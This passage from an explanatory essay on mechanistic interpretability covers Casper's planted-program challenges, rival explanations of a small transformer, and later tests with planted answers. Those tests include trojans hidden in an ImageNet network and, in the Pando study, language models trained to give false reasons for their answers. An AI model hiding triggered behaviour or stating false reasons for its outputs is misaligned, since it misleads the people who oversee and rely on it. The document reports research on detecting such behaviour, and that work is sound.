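2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Drop the fraction from $x^{1.5}$, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5.
4. If $x + y < 133$ and the total is below -3, add 5.5.
5. Give label 0 if the total is negative and label 1 otherwise.

In the row of the picture where $x = 50$, the first condition never holds, and the third step always contributes -4 because 353 leaves a remainder of 1. For $y$ up to 65, the second step subtracts 2 and the fourth adds 5.5, so the total is -0.5 and the label is 0. From 66 to 82, the second step no longer applies, so the total is 1.5 and the label is 1. From 83 upwards, the fourth step no longer applies either, so the total is -4 and the label is 0.

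Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this program. They first looked at attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much information to take from each input. When they fixed it at its average, the network still gave its original label for 92.9% of pairs, so they set attention aside. What remained was close to a pair of sums:

$$\text{label 1 if } a(x) + b(y) > s \ \text{ and } \ c(x) + d(y) > t$$

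Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are lists of stored values, one for each possible number, and $s$ and $t$ are thresholds. For example, in the row for 50, one sum could pass its threshold when $y$ is above 65 and the other when $y$ is below 83, so the label would be 1 only between those values. The four lists reproduced about 91.5% of the network's labels. They contained no square roots or remainders, so the solvers concluded that the network had mostly memorized its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the other pairs from their neighbours. This explanation scored about 94% under causal scrubbing, similar to the score for the Challenge 1 explanation.

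Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard this as a failure for mechanistic interpretability. They had wanted to know what the model was doing, and they did not expect the original program to improve their predictions of its behaviour. That expectation is doubtful as it stands, because Casper's program predicts 98.6% of the network's labels, more than the four lists do. But the program cannot predict which pairs the network gets wrong, or what happens when someone alters the network's activations.

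Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He could have insisted on the program, but he thought the solution was too thorough to reject. He still wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries in the picture, when it had learned the irregular bars that the third step produced very well.

Casper also thought that researchers' habit of choosing convenient tasks had encouraged the idea that networks contain programs that researchers could recover. If networks mostly interpolate between examples instead, there may be no program to find. This would weaken the case for "microscope AI", the proposal to learn about the world by studying what a network has learned about it. Casper cited theoretical work on very wide networks and the practical difficulty of interpretability research as further reasons for pessimism. He expected "very limited amounts of progress"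 from attempts to understand realistic models thoroughly.

Two small networks cannot establish how networks work in general, and the first of these, unlike the transformer, learned something very close to its planted rule. How much the lesson matters also depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a trojan needs to know what the network does, whether or not it resembles a tidy program, and the solvers' explanation of the transformer is the right kind for that. Microscope AI, however, works only if the network has captured the rule behind the data.

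RGRGRG thought that the transformer did contain a coherent algorithm. Every row of the picture follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, one change in either direction, or two changes in either order. RGRGRG believed that the network stores the pattern for each $x$ and roughly where the label changes. The row for 50 would be "0, then 1, then 0", with changes after 65 and 82. RGRGRG deliberately picked four of the 1,024 neurons in the network's middle layer, and the labels from these four added together matched the network's own on 98.7% of pairs. Attention also mattered more than the solvers had expected. Leaving one of its eight parts free and fixing the other seven raised agreement from 92.9% to 97.1%.

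RGRGRG suggested that the network could both interpolate and follow a coherent algorithm, by storing row patterns and estimating the points of change from nearby examples. Casper found the case for this structure compelling and offered another $500 to charity. But a table of row patterns isn't the program he wrote either, so his narrower point about recovering the program still holds.

RGRGRG was not certain of being even partly right, but pointed out that if the new account is correct and the earlier one wrong, causal scrubbing failed to expose a wrong explanation. The accounts may be partly compatible, because both involve stored values for $x$ and $y$. Still, causal scrubbing gave about the same score to an explanation RGRGRG accepted at once and one RGRGRG thought might be mostly wrong. That makes the method's success in Challenge 1 somewhat less impressive than Casper suggested.

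### Are toy problems worth solving?

Casper wanted future challenges to avoid toy problems. A commenter on his retrospective objected that he had not given enough support for ruling them out entirely. The commenter argued that toy problems are open to more people, cost less to work on and let researchers tackle one difficulty at a time. A new method may also perform too poorly at first to justify a large investment, and a standard set of toy problems could show which methods deserve more work. Researchers could later discard any methods that failed on larger models.

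Casper replied that toy problems, selective choices of models and tasks, and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive. The two disagreed partly about whether researchers who solve a toy problem go on to test their methods on larger models. The commenter's plan depends on this, and Casper complained that it rarely happened. Neither offered data on how often methods that began on toy problems later became useful.

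Toy challenges have continued with Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which offers a small trained network each month for people to reverse-engineer. One network predicts how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten. The series paused for the summer of 2026 and plans to return in September.

### Later tests with planted answers

In his retrospective, Casper described three ways to test an interpretability tool. Researchers can use it to predict how a network will treat unusual inputs, to change the network's behaviour in a controlled way, or to replace the network with a simpler program. Challenge 1 used the third test, and his next competition used the first, with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

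Casper and his colleagues had planted trojans in this network. The competition ran from September 2023 to 22 March 2024, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. For each of 12 trojans, entrants submitted ten machine-generated images or other clues to the trigger. The organizers planned to show these to 100 contractors, who would choose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved image generator. The organizers had also hidden four secret trojans for entrants to find by any means. Two entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified one. These results come from a much more realistic network than Casper's digit classifier, but entrants did not have to explain how the network carried out the hidden behaviour.

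In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied planted rules on a larger scale. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, from a description with ten fields like price and colour. Each copy followed a secret decision tree of one to four questions about the fields. The researchers trained some copies to give the true reason for an answer, some to give a false reason and some to give none.

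A second AI model saw ten descriptions with the copy's answers and wrote its best guess at the rule. A third model used that guess to predict the copy's answers to 90 more descriptions. The researchers repeated the test with the output of one interpretability tool added to the ten examples. This comparison gives a tool credit only for what it adds to the examples, which deals with the problem the clue image had exposed. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

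| What the guesser received | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the copy's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

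Relevance patching estimates how much each field contributed to the difference between the scores for yes and no. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started from the same kind of quantity in the digit network. The other three tools, which translate activations into words or break them into features and connections, added little or nothing. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores the tools gave the fields. Whether a field belonged to the secret rule explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores mostly depended on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it.

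Even relevance patching helped little with the hardest rules. With four questions and no trained reasons, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 60.8%, but always giving the more common answer could already be right up to about 60% of the time. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the procedure and raised accuracy by only one or two more percentage points.

These results are more relevant to Casper's hope for automated hypothesis generation than to what skilled people can do. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could choose their own inputs, follow up on surprises and alter the network, while the guesser in Pando received a fixed set of examples and one tool's output. Pando's main comparison also did not include principal component analysis, feature visualization or causal scrubbing.

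How a researcher plants an answer can also affect how easy it is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), on which Heimersheim was the last-named author, studied this in small language models. The researchers gave the models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military, and used up to seven training methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often, but the success of the interpretability tools still varied widely. It was often lower when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour would arise in practice. It was generally much lower again when a model had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

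In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules with a different method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Wang, Bau and Wallace also ran the relevance-patching test five times on one model with a three-question rule. The guesser wrote a different rule nearly every time, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a one-question rule, all five runs were perfect.

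Casper's first challenge used one network from one training run. The network was an image classifier trained only on the planted rule, so these findings about language models may not apply to it. But they suggest that the two groups of detectors might have been harder to find if he had trained the network differently.

### What Casper and Heimersheim have said since

In June 2023, after declaring both challenges solved, Casper still wrote that mechanistic interpretability had no big wins and few real-world applications. The survey he co-wrote with Heimersheim, Sharkey and colleagues appeared in January 2025, and in a journal that September. Because it was written jointly, it is weak evidence of whether Casper himself has become more hopeful.

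Heimersheim wrote in 2026 that he was worried "the community vastly overestimates the state of the field". He was responding to an essay by Nick Cammarata, whose earlier study of curve-detecting neurons Casper had found convincing. Heimersheim agreed that individual neurons may have clearer meanings than researchers had thought, but he did not expect studying them to be enough to understand large language models, because he thought such models spread their computations across many neurons. He also worried that looking at the examples that activate a neuron most can lead to a plausible but incomplete explanation, a risk that feature visualization shares.

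He still supports the search for what he calls "true features", the concepts a model uses in its computations, whether or not people have names for them. He expects full circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the network's parts, to work less well as models grow. In his recent research, he perturbs a model's activations in different directions and looks for directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. He hopes to list the active features this way without working out the whole circuit.
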